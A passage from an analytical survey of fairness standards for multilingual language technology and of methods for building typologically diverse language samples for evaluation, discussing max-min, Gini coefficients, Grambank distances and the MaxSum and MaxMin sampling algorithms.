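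Another standard requires only that everyone have enough. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) defines it as met when every group's expected benefit is above a threshold. With a threshold of 45, B and C pass and A fails; with 52, only B passes; with 60, none do. The result therefore depends almost entirely on the threshold, which would have to vary with the task. Someone who wants the gist of a news story can tolerate errors that would be dangerous in instructions for taking a medicine.

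### Priority to the worst-served language

Choudhury and Deshpande started from an inconsistency in how researchers choose between multilingual models, which learn from a hundred or so languages at once. Researchers accept slightly worse results in the best-resourced languages because learning them all together helps the others. But when each of two models is better in some languages, researchers usually pick the one with the higher average. Choudhury and Deshpande found no formal justification for this in the papers they examined. They propose max-min, which picks the model with the highest score in its worst language, as a better fit with the purpose of such models.

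The rule comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who applied it to the basic institutions of a society. One of Choudhury and Deshpande's two arguments for using it here is that any average needs weights, and the right weights may change after release as languages gain users or data. In the worst case for each system, all the weight falls on its lowest-scoring language, which gives A an average of 35, B 54 and C 50. A sufficiently cautious utilitarian would therefore choose B too. But this caution is extreme, because linguists have rough speaker numbers for most languages and there is no realistic future in which every user speaks Z.

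The other argument derives max-min from more basic principles, chiefly one that Choudhury and Deshpande call the least difference principle. Suppose two systems differ in only two languages, and one system scores higher in the worse-served language and lower in the better-served one, without reversing their order. Under the principle, that system is better because the gap is smaller. The principle sets no limit on how much the better-served language can lose. Scores of 36 and 40 count as better than scores of 35 and 95, even though one language gains a single point and the other loses 55. Anyone who finds that trade unacceptable can reject the principle, and with it the derivation.

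Max-min has the practical advantage of depending only on the order of the scores. Blasi and colleagues assumed that usefulness grows in proportion to the score. If it grew with the square root of the score instead, B would have a slightly higher average than A, but the max-min choice would stay the same. However, max-min needs scores that are comparable across languages, and many benchmarks are harder in one language than in another. Choudhury and Deshpande advise researchers to check whether the test for an unusually low-scoring language is reliable before applying any of these rules.

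To see how much the rule would matter, they reanalyzed published comparisons. On one 2020 benchmark, Unicoder, the model with the best overall average, would have won under max-min on seven of the nine tasks they tabulated. On another, XTREME, XLM-R had the highest average on all nine tasks, but a different model, MMTE, would have won three of them under max-min.

| Task | XLM-R: average | XLM-R: lowest | MMTE: average | MMTE: lowest |
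|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling parts of speech | 72.6 | 15.9 | 72.3 | 43.1 |
| Answering questions | 65.1 | 31.9 | 58.1 | 49.9 |
| Finding names in text | 65.4 | 1.3 | 58.3 | 3.9 |

For parts of speech, MMTE looks like the obvious choice, since its lowest score is 27 points higher and its average is almost as good. For names, choosing by max-min lowers the average by seven points to raise the lowest score from 1.3 to 3.9, and the system is useless in that language either way. The rule gets this case wrong because it doesn't account for the size of the gains and losses.

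Max-min can also change which language developers train on. They often have labelled examples in only one language and rely on the model to apply what it learns to other languages. In the Unicoder study, Spanish, Greek and Turkish were the best training languages by average score. Swahili was the best by lowest score, presumably because training on it raised the score in Swahili itself, where the models usually did worst.

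These models are long obsolete, but the same kind of conflict still comes up. Across nine of the languages *M-GATE* tested, from German to Quechua, Claude Fable 5 has a marginally higher average than GPT-5.5 with high reasoning (0.788 against 0.786), but its lowest score is lower (0.62 against 0.64). These differences are too small to justify choosing one model over the other, but a leaderboard that ranks by average would still put Claude Fable 5 first. Choudhury and Deshpande recommend leaderboards based on other standards as well, and ask researchers to state which standard they use.

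They also discuss desert, the idea that a gap is acceptable if it reflects the work people have put into a language, such as building datasets, and unacceptable if it reflects luck. On this view, grammar can create unfair gaps. A model that learns a task from English examples will do better in Dutch than in Japanese partly because Dutch happens to resemble English, an advantage Dutch speakers did nothing to earn. But if most of the gap between languages comes from data, as Arnett and Bergen's results suggest, the desert view might excuse most of it. That seems wrong, because research depends on money and Somali speakers did not choose to have a small economy. Once their lack of data also counts as bad luck, desert justifies very little of the inequality.

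### Low inequality in practice

*Evaluating the Diversity, Equity and Inclusion of NLP Technology* (Khanuja, Ruder and Talukdar, 2022) proposed the Gini coefficient as a measure of how unequally a model performs across languages. It applied the measure to the 22 languages listed in India's constitution, plus English, on four tasks. It also reported Blasi and colleagues' global score, weighted by speakers, and an efficiency score for speed and memory, because even a good model doesn't help people whose devices cannot run it.

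The average Gini coefficient was about 0.76 even for the best models, and it barely differed between models. Khanuja and colleagues take this as a sign that better averages had mostly made the "rich richer". But the calculation gives a language a score of zero if it has no test, and most of the 23 languages had no test for most tasks. Only English, Hindi and Urdu had a test for judging whether one sentence follows from another. If a model had done equally well in all three, the coefficient for that task would still have been 20 ÷ 23, or 0.87. The reported values are 0.87 and 0.88, so no model could have lowered them noticeably.

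Among the languages with tests, the coefficient averaged between 0.035 and 0.10, depending on the model. Khanuja and colleagues give these figures in an appendix and acknowledge that the headline figure does not capture differences between tested languages. Their study is therefore good evidence that most of India's official languages lacked tests in 2022, but it provides little evidence of how unequal the models were.

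Leaving out untested languages creates a different problem, because a developer could then lower the Gini coefficient by dropping the lowest-scoring language from the benchmark. This would also raise the minimum score, so max-min has the same problem. The Gini coefficient also doesn't measure overall quality. If every score of system B fell by half, its coefficient would still be 0.085.

Khanuja and colleagues asked how to divide a fixed number of labelled examples among seven languages when training a model to find names in text. Their algorithm repeatedly gave the next example to the language where it would most improve the global score and the Gini coefficient together. The result was close to an equal split. One model reached a speaker-weighted score of 74.1 with 1,000 examples split equally, compared with 70.5 with 10,000 examples in English alone. This is probably because each of the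 first few hundred examples in a neglected language improves the score much more than the ten-thousandth in English.

Tokenisers show a similar pattern. *Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding* (2025) proposes building a tokeniser's vocabulary so that each new entry helps the language whose text currently splits into the most pieces. This cut the Gini coefficient of token counts across languages from 0.064 to 0.019 or less, while other measures of quality stayed about the same. *Equity with Efficiency* (2026) compared this method with several others and found that it had the lowest inequality at every vocabulary size and competitive efficiency. MYTE, another tokeniser in that comparison, resembles system C because its inequality was fairly low but it compressed text the least.

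So equality and average benefit may conflict less than the three systems suggest, at least while small investments in neglected languages still bring large gains. Labelled examples and vocabulary entries require little investment, but gathering text in a language that people seldom write requires more, so the conflict could be much sharper there.

### Parity of participation and human rights

A company could meet any of these standards without asking speakers what to build. The philosopher Nancy Fraser sets a broader standard, under which justice requires social arrangements that "permit all to participate as peers in social life". This condition, called parity of participation, has three parts: a fair distribution of resources, recognition of people as equals whatever their culture, and representation in the decisions that affect them. *It's a Global Village (If You Speak the Right Language)*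 (Mor, 2025) applies all three to language AI.

Mor includes under distribution both the obvious losses, such as poorer access to information, education and health services, and harm from errors. Moderation software that handles a language badly may flag sarcasm or political criticism as abuse, and the platform may then delete the post or ban its author. Governments also increasingly use AI, and its errors can lead to unjustified penalties. People can suffer these harms without choosing to use a language model.

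Recognition, in Fraser's sense, means that people should not have to adopt a dominant culture to be respected as equals. Mor argues that machine translation cannot provide this, because speakers of other languages still get the benefits of technology only through English or another dominant language. Text translated from a dominant language also carries the topics and values of its source. This complaint is close to what philosophers call epistemic injustice, which is wronging people as knowers. Mor also cites models' poor performance in some languages as a sign that institutions hold those languages in low regard. This inference is weaker, since a shortage of text would produce the same performance without any contempt.

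Fairness in representation concerns who gets a say. Fraser holds that everyone subject to an institution should have a voice in it, wherever they live, and the leading American AI companies have users all over the world. Mor points out that the US executive order on AI of October 2023, which President Trump rescinded in January 2025, dealt with discrimination but did not mention language. The Council of Europe's AI treaty does not address language gaps either. Human-rights experts helped draft it, but apparently no language organisations did.

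Fraser's framework explains how a system with excellent scores could still be unfair, for example if it serves a community that had no say in how developers collected its recordings. But it does not help a developer choose between A and B, so it supplements the other standards. *Why AI Is WEIRD and Should Not Be This Way* (Mihalcea, Ignat and colleagues, 2024) combines both kinds of standard, calling for even performance across groups and a worldwide workforce to build the systems.

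Mor then argues that much of this is already a legal duty. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights requires states to secure its rights regardless of language (Article 2) and to let citizens take part in public affairs on the same terms (Article 25). It also forbids states to deny linguistic minorities the use of their own language (Article 27). A companion treaty on economic, social and cultural rights adds the right to take part in cultural life and to benefit from scientific progress (Article 15). These treaties bind the states that have ratified them, and Mor derives from them duties to fund datasets and benchmarks in neglected languages, to reconsider how tokenisers process those languages, and to give their speakers a place in lawmaking.

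Companies have lighter responsibilities. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, are not legally binding, though Meta, Microsoft and Apple have adopted them. Mor reads them as requiring AI companies to assess how their products affect speakers of neglected languages, address the gaps they find, and offer a way to complain. A company like Google has greater responsibilities under the principles than a small one. A UN project on applying the principles to technology warns that poor performance for some linguistic groups "may in itself constitute a form of discrimination".

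These articles do not easily support a duty to build language technology. On its face, Article 27 stops a state from suppressing a language but does not make it pay for a translator. The argument for such a duty is much stronger where the state itself uses the software. A government that decides people's cases with a tool that misreads their language is treating them worse because of that language.

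### Speakers who also know a dominant language

All the scores so far assume that a speaker of Z uses the system in Z, but many would not. If 80% of Z's speakers are also fluent in X and use system A in X, they get a score of 95, and the average for Z's speakers is 83 instead of 35. Y, at 80, is then the worst-served group under A. With the same adjustment, B's lowest group average is 70, so A is now better even by max-min. On this view, scoring each language separately overstates the loss.

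People's behaviour partly supports the objection. *Beyond Bilingual* (Bush, Minnaar and colleagues, 2026) studied 42 university students in Curaçao and Aruba, where many people speak Dutch, English, Spanish and the local creole, Papiamentu (Papiamento in Aruba). Of these students, 83% preferred the creole with friends and 74% with family, but 67% preferred English for AI. In *Language Preferences and Practices in Multilingual EdTech* (2026), learners could take a course in English, Leb-Lango (a language of northern Uganda) or both. About 58% used only English, 11% only Leb-Lango and 32% both. But in *RealityTest* (2026), Spanish speakers used AI in Spanish, while most participants whose main language was Hindi reported using it in English.

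However, people may choose English because they expect the software to handle their own language badly, so the choice does not show that they lose nothing by it. One student in Bush and colleagues' experiment wrote in Papiamentu, got a reply in Spanish, and switched to English to demand "Speak Papiamentu!" Papiamentu and Spanish together made up 15% of the students' messages when the chatbot asked about university and 24% when it asked about local food and culture, though the difference could be chance in so small a sample. The share rose from 3% to 22% among the 18 students who talked to GPT-5.5 and hardly changed among those who used Llama 4 Maverick.

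Who can switch to English matters more. Most of the learners who used only English had been to secondary school, a higher share than among those who used only Leb-Lango, and one wanted a certificate for jobs outside the community. University students in Curaçao are an even more select group. Most people in Malawi can't switch because they don't know English. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) found that in Africa and in Asia and Oceania, the share of users who mainly use AI in English is higher than the estimated share of the population who know English. One explanation is that early users are unusually well educated, and another is that some people use English despite knowing it poorly.

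Non-native speakers who use English also get somewhat worse answers. Reusens, Borchert and colleagues (2024), in *Native Design Bias*, collected over 12,000 annotations from 124 people and found that models performed differently for native and non-native speakers. Answers to non-native speakers got even worse when the model identified them as non-native. To look for the cause, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, had a model translate real Chinese requests into English at different levels of fluency and gave a sample of 5,000 to 34 open models. The models did not copy spelling mistakes into their answers, but requests with weak vocabulary or organisation got answers with the same weaknesses.

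The effect was modest. Each additional point on a four-point scale for an aspect of fluency, such as vocabulary, raised the quality of the answer by 0.04 to 0.14 points out of five. Moving from the bottom of the scale to the top would raise it by about 0.4 points at most for any one aspect. Zhou and colleagues used simulated learners' English and looked only at the first reply, so real users could lose more or less. Still, a Fijian speaker with imperfect English may well be better off using English than Fijian.

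The objection therefore holds for fluent bilinguals on most practical tasks, though Fraser would still object that they have to assimilate to get access. It fails for people who speak only Z, who remain at 35 under system A even though the group average is 83. They are also likely to be older, poorer or less schooled than their bilingual neighbours. A developer who wants to help the worst served should count only the speakers who have no well-served language to fall back on.

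### Communities that may not want more technology

Another objection is that a higher score may not be a benefit. Bird (2022) argues in *Local Languages, Third Spaces, and other High-Resource Scenarios* that local languages serve different functions from standardised ones, so giving every language the same tools is the wrong goal. People who use one language at home and another for school and official business may have no use for a chatbot that writes formal letters in the home language. Better technology can also harm speakers, because software that can translate a minority language can help a hostile government monitor the people who use it.

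One reply is that building a tool gives speakers a choice they would otherwise lack, since no one has to use it. This is fair for a keyboard or a translator that people can ignore. But building a tool may require a community's recordings and time, and other people control how some tools are used, as in Mor's examples of moderation and official decisions. Those examples also count against leaving a language alone, because a platform will moderate posts in it whether or not its speakers wanted language technology, and an inaccurate system will punish some of them by mistake.

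The objection does not excuse the gap between Quechua and German, because Quechua speakers who pay for translation evidently want it. But it does affect how to interpret the thousands of languages for which nobody has built anything. Blasi and colleagues' global score gives each of them a utility of 0, whether its speakers have asked for a translation tool for years or would refuse one. Only the first case is clearly unfair, and neither the score nor the Gini coefficient can distinguish the two.

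## How a typologically diverse language sample is built

All of these standards of fairness depend on scores, but nobody can test a system in 7,000 languages, so researchers have to test it in a few and hope the results hold for the rest. Linguists who look for general patterns in human language have the same problem, and since the 1970s they have developed methods for choosing which languages to study.

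### How linguists choose languages

In *Phenomenon-Based Language Sampling*, Miestamo (2025) credits Alan Bell with bringing three terms from general sampling theory into linguistics in 1978. The universe is everything a study aims to describe, such as all human languages. The frame is the part of the universe the researcher can access, such as the languages with a published grammar. The sample is the set of languages the researcher studies.

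A sample can include only languages in the sampling frame, however they are selected. In NLP the frame is usually small, because each language needs test data and, if languages are chosen by grammar, a grammatical description. Ploeger and colleagues could match only 105 of the 195 languages in the translation benchmark FLORES-200 to Grambank, and 7 of the 11 in TyDiQA. Grambank has no entries even for German, Spanish, Bulgarian or Romanian, according to *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026).

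Rijkhoff and Bakker (1998), in *Language sampling*, distinguish random, probability and variety sampling. A random sample takes languages without any criteria. It has to be large, because big families dominate small samples. The Niger-Congo family has more than 1,000 of the roughly 8,000 languages in Glottolog, a catalogue of the world's languages, so 20 random picks would include at least two or three Niger-Congo languages on average and miss most small families.

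A probability sample is used to test general claims, so its languages should be independent. If 50 related languages all put the verb before the object because their common ancestor did, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to 50. Typologists therefore take only a few languages from each family and region. This limits the size of the sample, because researchers eventually run out of unrelated languages.

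A variety sample should capture as many kinds of grammar as possible, including rare ones. Adding languages to such a sample nearly always improves it, because each one may have an unusual grammatical feature.

Most NLP researchers instead use convenience samples, which consist of whatever languages already have data. Ploeger and colleagues surveyed 110 papers that claimed typological diversity and found a median of 11 languages per paper. English appeared in 63 papers, German in 60, Russian in 58 and Finnish in 57, while no language of the Americas appeared in more than 10. In many of the papers, the researchers gave no reason for their choice of languages, and in most of the others they described the languages' diversity only after choosing them.

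Typologists now do part of the work of sampling with statistical models, which can estimate how much of the resemblance between languages comes from common ancestry or contact and then discount it. Guzmán Naranjo and Becker (2021), in *Inclusive sampling and bias control in language typology*, built such a model for 778 languages to test whether those that put the object before the verb tend to use suffixes rather than prefixes. They then deliberately skewed the data by adding ten more copies of each of ten Indo-European languages, and the estimates hardly changed. They concluded that researchers should include as much data as they can and correct for bias afterwards.

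Miestamo and Sinnemäki (2025), in *Sampling matters*, accept the correction but still want careful sampling. They compare a sample of 200 languages from 50 to 100 families with one of 190 Austronesian languages and 10 Tupian languages from South America. A model can discount the resemblances among the 190, but it cannot supply kinds of grammar that neither family has. Likewise, a researcher can give surplus European languages in a benchmark less weight, but no weighting will show how a system handles a type of language the benchmark lacks.

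### Why typologists avoid selecting on grammar, and software testers need not

Typologists usually build a grammatically diverse sample by choosing languages from different families and regions, using family and region as a stand-in for grammar. They avoid choosing languages by the grammatical features they are studying, because the selection can create the result. Suppose that 45 of 100 languages put the verb before the object and have prepositions, 45 put it after the object and have postpositions, and the other 10 are split evenly between the two mixed types. The two traits are strongly linked, but a linguist who chose four languages to be as different as possible on these traits would take one of each type and find no link.

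Ploeger and colleagues argue, in both the survey and the later framework, that this circularity doesn't arise in NLP. NLP researchers measure a system's performance, and choosing languages with different word orders does not determine how well a translation system handles them. The argument seems right, because experimenters routinely choose test cases by a suspected cause, whereas choosing them by their scores would bias the result. The circularity would return only for software that predicts grammatical features.

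NLP researchers also have less reason to care why two languages resemble each other. Typologists care greatly whether a shared word order comes from inheritance, contact or chance, but a translation system has to handle the same word order in each case.

### From grammar to distance

Ploeger and colleagues' framework builds a sample in three steps. It turns each language's grammar into a list of numbers, calculates the distance between every pair of languages, and runs an algorithm that picks languages far apart from each other.

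The numbers come from Grambank. Of its 195 features, 189 are yes-or-no questions. The other six concern word order and allow more answers. For example, a numeral may come before the noun, after it, or in either position. Ploeger and colleagues recode these six as yes-or-no questions too, which gives each language a vector of 209 values, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* (2026) summarises the features as ranging from case marking and agreement to basic word order and the expression of tense. They do not cover sounds, vocabulary or writing systems.

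Grambank suits this purpose partly because its makers tried to avoid questions whose answers follow from each other. If a database recorded both whether a language has any case marking and whether it has a dative case, a yes to the second would imply a yes to the first, and case would count twice in any distance between languages. Looser correlations remain, so features that go together still carry extra weight as a group. For example, verb-object languages tend to have prepositions, so two languages that differ in one of these features will often differ in the other.

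The distance is Euclidean, which means the ordinary straight-line distance extended from two or three dimensions to 209. With values of only 0 and 1, it depends simply on how many features two languages disagree on. Many entries have gaps, however, so the formula scales up from the features with known values:

distance = √(209 ÷ s × m)

Here, s is the number of features with a known value in both languages, and m is the number of those features on which they differ. If s is 160 and m is 40, the distance is √(209 ÷ 160 × 40), or about 7.2. This amounts to assuming that the languages would also differ on a quarter of the 49 features for which at least one of them has no known value. If m were 80, the distance would be about 10.2.

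*Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* uses a simpler measure, m ÷ s, which is 0.25 in the first case. The Euclidean version is the square root of this number times a constant, so both measures rank pairs of languages in the same order.

Every feature has the same weight in this calculation, so a difference in articles moves two languages as far apart as a difference in case marking, even though one may cause a translator much more trouble than the other. Researchers can restrict the calculation to the features relevant to their task, but they would first need to know which features are relevant, and multilingual testing is partly meant to find that out.

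### MaxSum and MaxMin

Comparing every possible sample is hopeless. There are more than 10⁴⁹ ways to choose 20 languages from the 2,467 varieties in Grambank, and no known efficient method is certain to find the best one. Ploeger and colleagues use two greedy algorithms, which add one language at a time and never go back on a choice. Both begin with the language whose distances to all the others have the largest total. This is the most unusual language in the frame. Both then add the language farthest from it. From the third language on, they work differently:

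- MaxSum adds the language with the largest total distance to the languages already in the sample.
- MaxMin looks up each candidate's distance to its closest match in the sample, and adds the candidate for which this distance is largest.

Four invented languages show the difference.

| | A | B | C | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 10 | 9 | 5 | 24 |
| B | 10 | – | 2 | 5 | 17 |
| C | 9 | 2 | – | 5 | 16 |
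| D | 5 | 5 | 5 | – | 15 |

A has the largest total distance, so both algorithms take it first. B is farthest from A, so it comes next. MaxSum then adds C because its total distance to A and B (9 + 2 = 11) is larger than D's (5 + 5 = 10). MaxMin compares only the distance to the nearer of A and B, which is 2 for C and 5 for D, so it adds D.

The MaxSum sample of A, B and C has a larger total distance (21, against 20 for A, B and D), but B and C are nearly the same. This tends to happen with MaxSum because two very unusual languages can still resemble each other. In the MaxMin sample, no two languages are less than 5 apart.

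Ploeger and colleagues designed MaxSum as a form of variety sampling. It seeks out extremes, so it suits a developer who wants to know how badly a system might do. MaxMin is their counterpart to probability sampling and suits a developer who wants an even spread of grammatical types. (It has nothing to do with the max-min standard of fairness, which concerns the lowest score.)

The parallel with probability sampling is loose, though. Independent languages can resemble each other by chance, and MaxMin would avoid such a pair as readily as two close relatives. Avoiding near-duplicates is useful, but it doesn't ensure independence. Spreading a sample evenly across types also doesn't make it representative of the world's languages. If 90 out of 100 languages had similar grammars and the other ten were unusual in different ways, a MaxMin sample of ten would consist mostly of the unusual ones.

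### Four measures of diversity

To compare their samples with others, Ploeger and colleagues use four measures.

Mean pairwise distance is the average distance over all pairs of languages in the sample. It is 21 ÷ 3, or 7, for A, B and C, and about 6.7 for A, B and D.

Feature value overlap is the average share of features on which two languages in the sample have the same value. Lower overlap means a more diverse sample.

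Feature value inclusion is the share of each feature's possible values that occur at least once in the sample, averaged over all features. A yes-or-no feature scores 1 if both values occur in the sample and 0.5 if only one does.

Entropy measures how evenly the values are spread. If p is the share of languages with a yes for a feature, its entropy is

H = −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

A feature's entropy is 0 when all the languages agree and 1 when they split evenly, and the measure is again the average over all features. Unlike inclusion, entropy depends on how evenly the languages are split. If four out of five languages have articles, both values are present, so inclusion is at its maximum, but the entropy is only 0.72. If two out of five have articles, inclusion is the same and the entropy is 0.97.

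The table gives results for samples of 20 languages from Grambank, with distances rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The convenience sample consists of the languages that appear most often in the papers claiming typological diversity. Figures for the three random methods are averages over ten draws. A genus is a branch of a family, such as Germanic within Indo-European.

| Method | Mean pairwise distance | Feature value overlap | Feature value inclusion | Entropy |
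|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convenience | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.65 |
| Random | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| Random, spread over families | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Random, spread over genera | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| MaxMin | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| MaxSum | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.86 |

MaxSum and MaxMin do best on every measure, but this was almost inevitable because all four measures use the same features as the selection. Mean pairwise distance is roughly what MaxSum maximises. Entropy is also tied to how the languages are selected. If 20 languages split evenly on a feature, 100 of the 190 pairs differ on it, but if they split 19 to 1, only 19 pairs do. Selecting languages that differ therefore pushes every feature towards an even split, where entropy is highest. A better test would select languages on some features and measure diversity on others.

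In the rest of the table, the languages that NLP researchers have most often called typologically diverse are less diverse than a random draw from Grambank. Spreading a sample across language families, the most common systematic method in NLP, hardly improves on the random draw, since the differences are no larger than the variation between draws.

A highly diverse sample can also misrepresent how common features are. The entropy of the random samples, 0.68, roughly reflects how common each feature is in the database. MaxSum reaches 0.86 by including rare features more often than they occur there. A feature found in one language out of 20 has an entropy of 0.29, and a sample can only raise that by overrepresenting the feature. MaxSum samples are therefore more diverse than Grambank itself, which helps to explain why they lead to lower estimates of performance than MaxMin samples.

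The apparent size of a difference in diversity depends heavily on the measure. *emb-diversity* (2026), which describes a tool for measuring data diversity, compares Dutch, Danish, Swedish and German with Dutch, Hungarian, Basque and Yoruba. Mean pairwise distance is almost five times as high for the second group (0.375 against 0.079). The Vendi score, which can be read as the number of truly distinct items in a set, rises from 1.3 to 2.4, and graph entropy rises only from 4.0 to 4.3. All three measures correctly rank the second group as more diverse, but calling one benchmark "twice as diverse" as another means little without naming the measure.

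These measures can also help researchers decide how many languages to test. In the comparison by Ploeger and colleagues, feature value inclusion levelled off at about 20 languages. In the real samples they surveyed earlier, it levelled off only at about 40, and average distance barely rose with sample size. Researchers usually add languages that already have data, and these tend to resemble the ones already in the sample. MKQA, a question-answering benchmark, has 25 languages but only average diversity. It includes English, German, Dutch, Swedish, Danish and Norwegian.

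### Why family is a poor stand-in for grammar

Spreading a sample over language families adds little typological diversity, even though related languages often have similar grammars. One reason is that families differ greatly in size and internal variety. A method that takes one language from each family is certain to include Basque, which has no relatives, but gives each Niger-Congo language less than one chance in a thousand. It also lets either Hindi or Dutch represent Indo-European, so two researchers who follow the same rule can end up with very different samples. Linguists also disagree about where some families begin and end, and related languages that lose contact can develop different grammars within a few thousand years.

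Another reason is that choosing unrelated languages does not ensure large grammatical differences. In the survey, Ploeger and colleagues used an older set of grammatical distances, in which Danish is 0.22 from Norwegian, 0.59 from Spanish and 0.69 from Japanese. Most of the increase comes from moving outside the Germanic branch, and moving outside the Indo-European family adds only 0.10 more. The languages in the 110 papers were, on average, 0.94 apart in ancestry but only 0.64 apart in sentence structure.

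The most direct evidence comes from Grambank, where Ploeger and colleagues matched each language with the one that shares the most feature values with it. For 32.42% of the languages, the closest match belonged to another family. A researcher who picks languages from different families can therefore easily end up with two that have very similar grammars.

The same figure means that the closest match is a relative about two-thirds of the time, far more often than chance would produce among more than 200 families. Related languages clearly tend to have similar grammars. According to the survey, families form visible clusters when linguists plot Grambank's languages on a map of grammatical similarity. But the clusters are wide and overlap, so the fact that two languages are unrelated is weak evidence that they are very different.

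Ploeger and colleagues also report that for most of the 25 largest families, two members share fewer than 60% of their feature values on average. This is harder to interpret, because the random samples in the table have an overlap of 66%, and related languages can hardly be less alike than randomly chosen ones. The likely explanation is missing data, since an undescribed feature cannot match and so lowers the overlap, and the random samples left out the most poorly described languages. If the search for closest matches included those languages, the figure of 32.42% may be somewhat too high. The case against relying on family does not depend on that figure, however, because the comparison of 20-language samples also supports it.

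Language family still matters for features that Grambank does not record, such as vocabulary. Portuguese and Spanish have thousands of similar words, which help a system trained on one to handle the other, regardless of their grammars. A researcher testing how a system handles unfamiliar vocabulary has good reason to choose unrelated languages.

### Missing data, creoles and languages as points

Gaps in the database can make a language look more unusual than it is. Suppose linguists have described a language on only ten features, and it differs from most others on eight of them. The formula scales this up to a distance of almost 13, out of a possible 14.5. Both algorithms start with the most distant language, so they would select such a language first. To prevent this, Ploeger and colleagues drop every language with more than 25% of its values missing. They also remove entries that describe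 whole groups of languages, such as Oceanic.

Dropping languages is a problem because the ones that linguists have studied least are probably also among those with the least technology. The vectors in *emb-diversity* instead fill in missing values from similar languages, which keeps more languages available for sampling but makes the poorly described ones look more ordinary than they may be. An earlier method by the linguist Östen Dahl removed the less well documented language from every pair that was too similar. Ploeger and colleagues object that this favours languages that already have the most written about them. Their own cut-off has the same bias, though it only excludes languages below the threshold.

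Measuring the distance between languages by their grammar does solve a problem with creoles, languages that grew out of contact between speakers of several others. Linguists cannot easily place a creole on one branch of a family tree, and some leave creoles and pidgins out of their samples. Doing the same in NLP would exclude Papiamentu and Nigerian Pidgin, which has tens of millions of speakers. Guzmán Naranjo and Becker raise the same difficulty for sign languages. A distance based on grammar requires only a description of the language, so researchers don't have to decide what its ancestors are.

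But describing a language as a vector of values simplifies it. A yes-or-no value can record that a language allows a certain word order, but not whether its speakers use that order in 95% of sentences or in 55%. Two languages can therefore share a value even if their texts look quite different. The vector also gives a whole language a single position, as if all its speakers used the same grammar. Ploeger and colleagues accept that treating languages as points in space is "by default simplistic" and ask researchers to consider other factors as well. Their algorithms can use any kind of distance, which they show by choosing 20 languages as far apart as possible on the map. Geographic distance can also mislead because, as Guzmán Naranjo and Becker point out, 100 kilometres in Siberia are not the same as 100 kilometres in the Amazon.

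## What typological sampling corrects in evaluation, and what it leaves unexplained

A grammatically diverse set of test languages is worth assembling only if it measures a system more accurately than the languages researchers would otherwise have used. Most of the evidence that it does comes from the 2024 survey by Ploeger and colleagues and their experiments with their sampling framework. This is strong evidence against the languages researchers usually pick, but much weaker evidence for choosing languages by grammar, because most languages with unusual grammars also have little text.

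### What researchers have called diverse

Ploeger and colleagues searched the titles and abstracts of about 153,000 papers, published up to 2023, for phrases like "languages of diverse typologies". They found 194 papers and judged that 110 of them claimed to use a typologically diverse set of languages. The search missed papers that make the claim only in the main text, so the true number is higher.

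The sets ranged from 2 to 90 languages, with a median of 11, and leaned heavily towards Europe. Four papers never named their languages. Of the 315 languages used, 160 appeared in only one paper. The claims also spread beyond these papers, because 38 of the 110 released a dataset, and people who use a dataset tend to repeat its description.

The least diverse set by average grammatical distance was English, French and Spanish, which all have articles and prepositions and put the verb before the object. The most diverse set also had only three languages: North Sámi, Galician and Kazakh.

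Average distance between languages can mislead on its own, because a very small set of languages can score high on it. One corpus of two languages has an average distance of 0.84 but includes only 39% of Grambank's feature values. A 90-language dataset on inflection has a lower average distance, 0.76, but includes 92% of the values. Ploeger and colleagues ask anyone who claims diversity to report a measure of it. It would be better to report both average distance and the share of feature values included.

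### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Some researchers have since followed the advice. *Multilingual Vision-Language Models, A Survey* (2025) reports average grammatical distance for benchmarks that combine images and text, and notes that one with 36 languages is much less diverse than some with fewer languages. Others use far more languages than the old median. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) presents 101 languages as a typologically diverse set.

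But availability still largely decides which languages researchers test. For example, in *Which Language Should a Skeleton Speak?* (October 2026), Lim, Song and colleagues had a model outline a mathematics problem before solving it, and tested which language the outline should be in. They translated school-level problems into 34 languages, each with less than 0.05% of the text in a large web collection. They write that they considered typological diversity when choosing the languages, but they describe a spread over families, scripts and regions, and give no measure of grammatical distance.

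Fifteen of the 34 languages then dropped out of the main comparison. Lim and colleagues kept a language only if the model produced an average of at least 180 usable answers out of 250, and an answer was usable only if it was in the right language. This removed Quechua, Guarani, Yoruba and Somali, along with every Austronesian language. Of the 19 languages left, 17 normally put the verb after both subject and object. Nine are Indo-European, one (Amharic) is African and none comes from the Americas.

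The loss matters for the paper's own conclusions. Lim and colleagues suggest that an outline can help when its language resembles the target language in word order and word structure. For instance, accuracy in Basque was 6.3 points higher with a Korean outline than with an English one. But only two of the 19 languages, Lao and Maltese, put the verb before the object, so the sample can hardly test whether word order makes the difference. The filter also nearly selects languages by score, since a model that cannot write a language usually does badly in it. Lim and colleagues also publish unfiltered accuracies and call most of these patterns exploratory.

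The supply of tests limits which languages anyone can evaluate. In *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*, Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues (2026) audited 51 multilingual benchmarks, which draw on 242 datasets in 219 languages. Indo-European languages make up 38% of those 219 languages but only about 6 or 7% of the world's languages. The audited benchmarks include two Quechuan languages and none from the Oceanic branch of Austronesian.

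Many of the 219 languages also get very little testing. The ten best-resourced languages have tests for a median of 14 kinds of task, while low-resource languages typically have tests for one to three, mostly translation and sorting texts by topic or sentiment. Uppadhyay and colleagues report that more than a third of the languages appear in only one dataset, but their count, 48 of 219, is 22%. By either figure, researchers have no second dataset to check results against for dozens of languages.

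These few papers cannot show how common each practice has become, which would require repeating the survey. They suggest that sets have grown and measurement has begun, but that most researchers still start from the languages that already have data.

### Reweighting an existing benchmark

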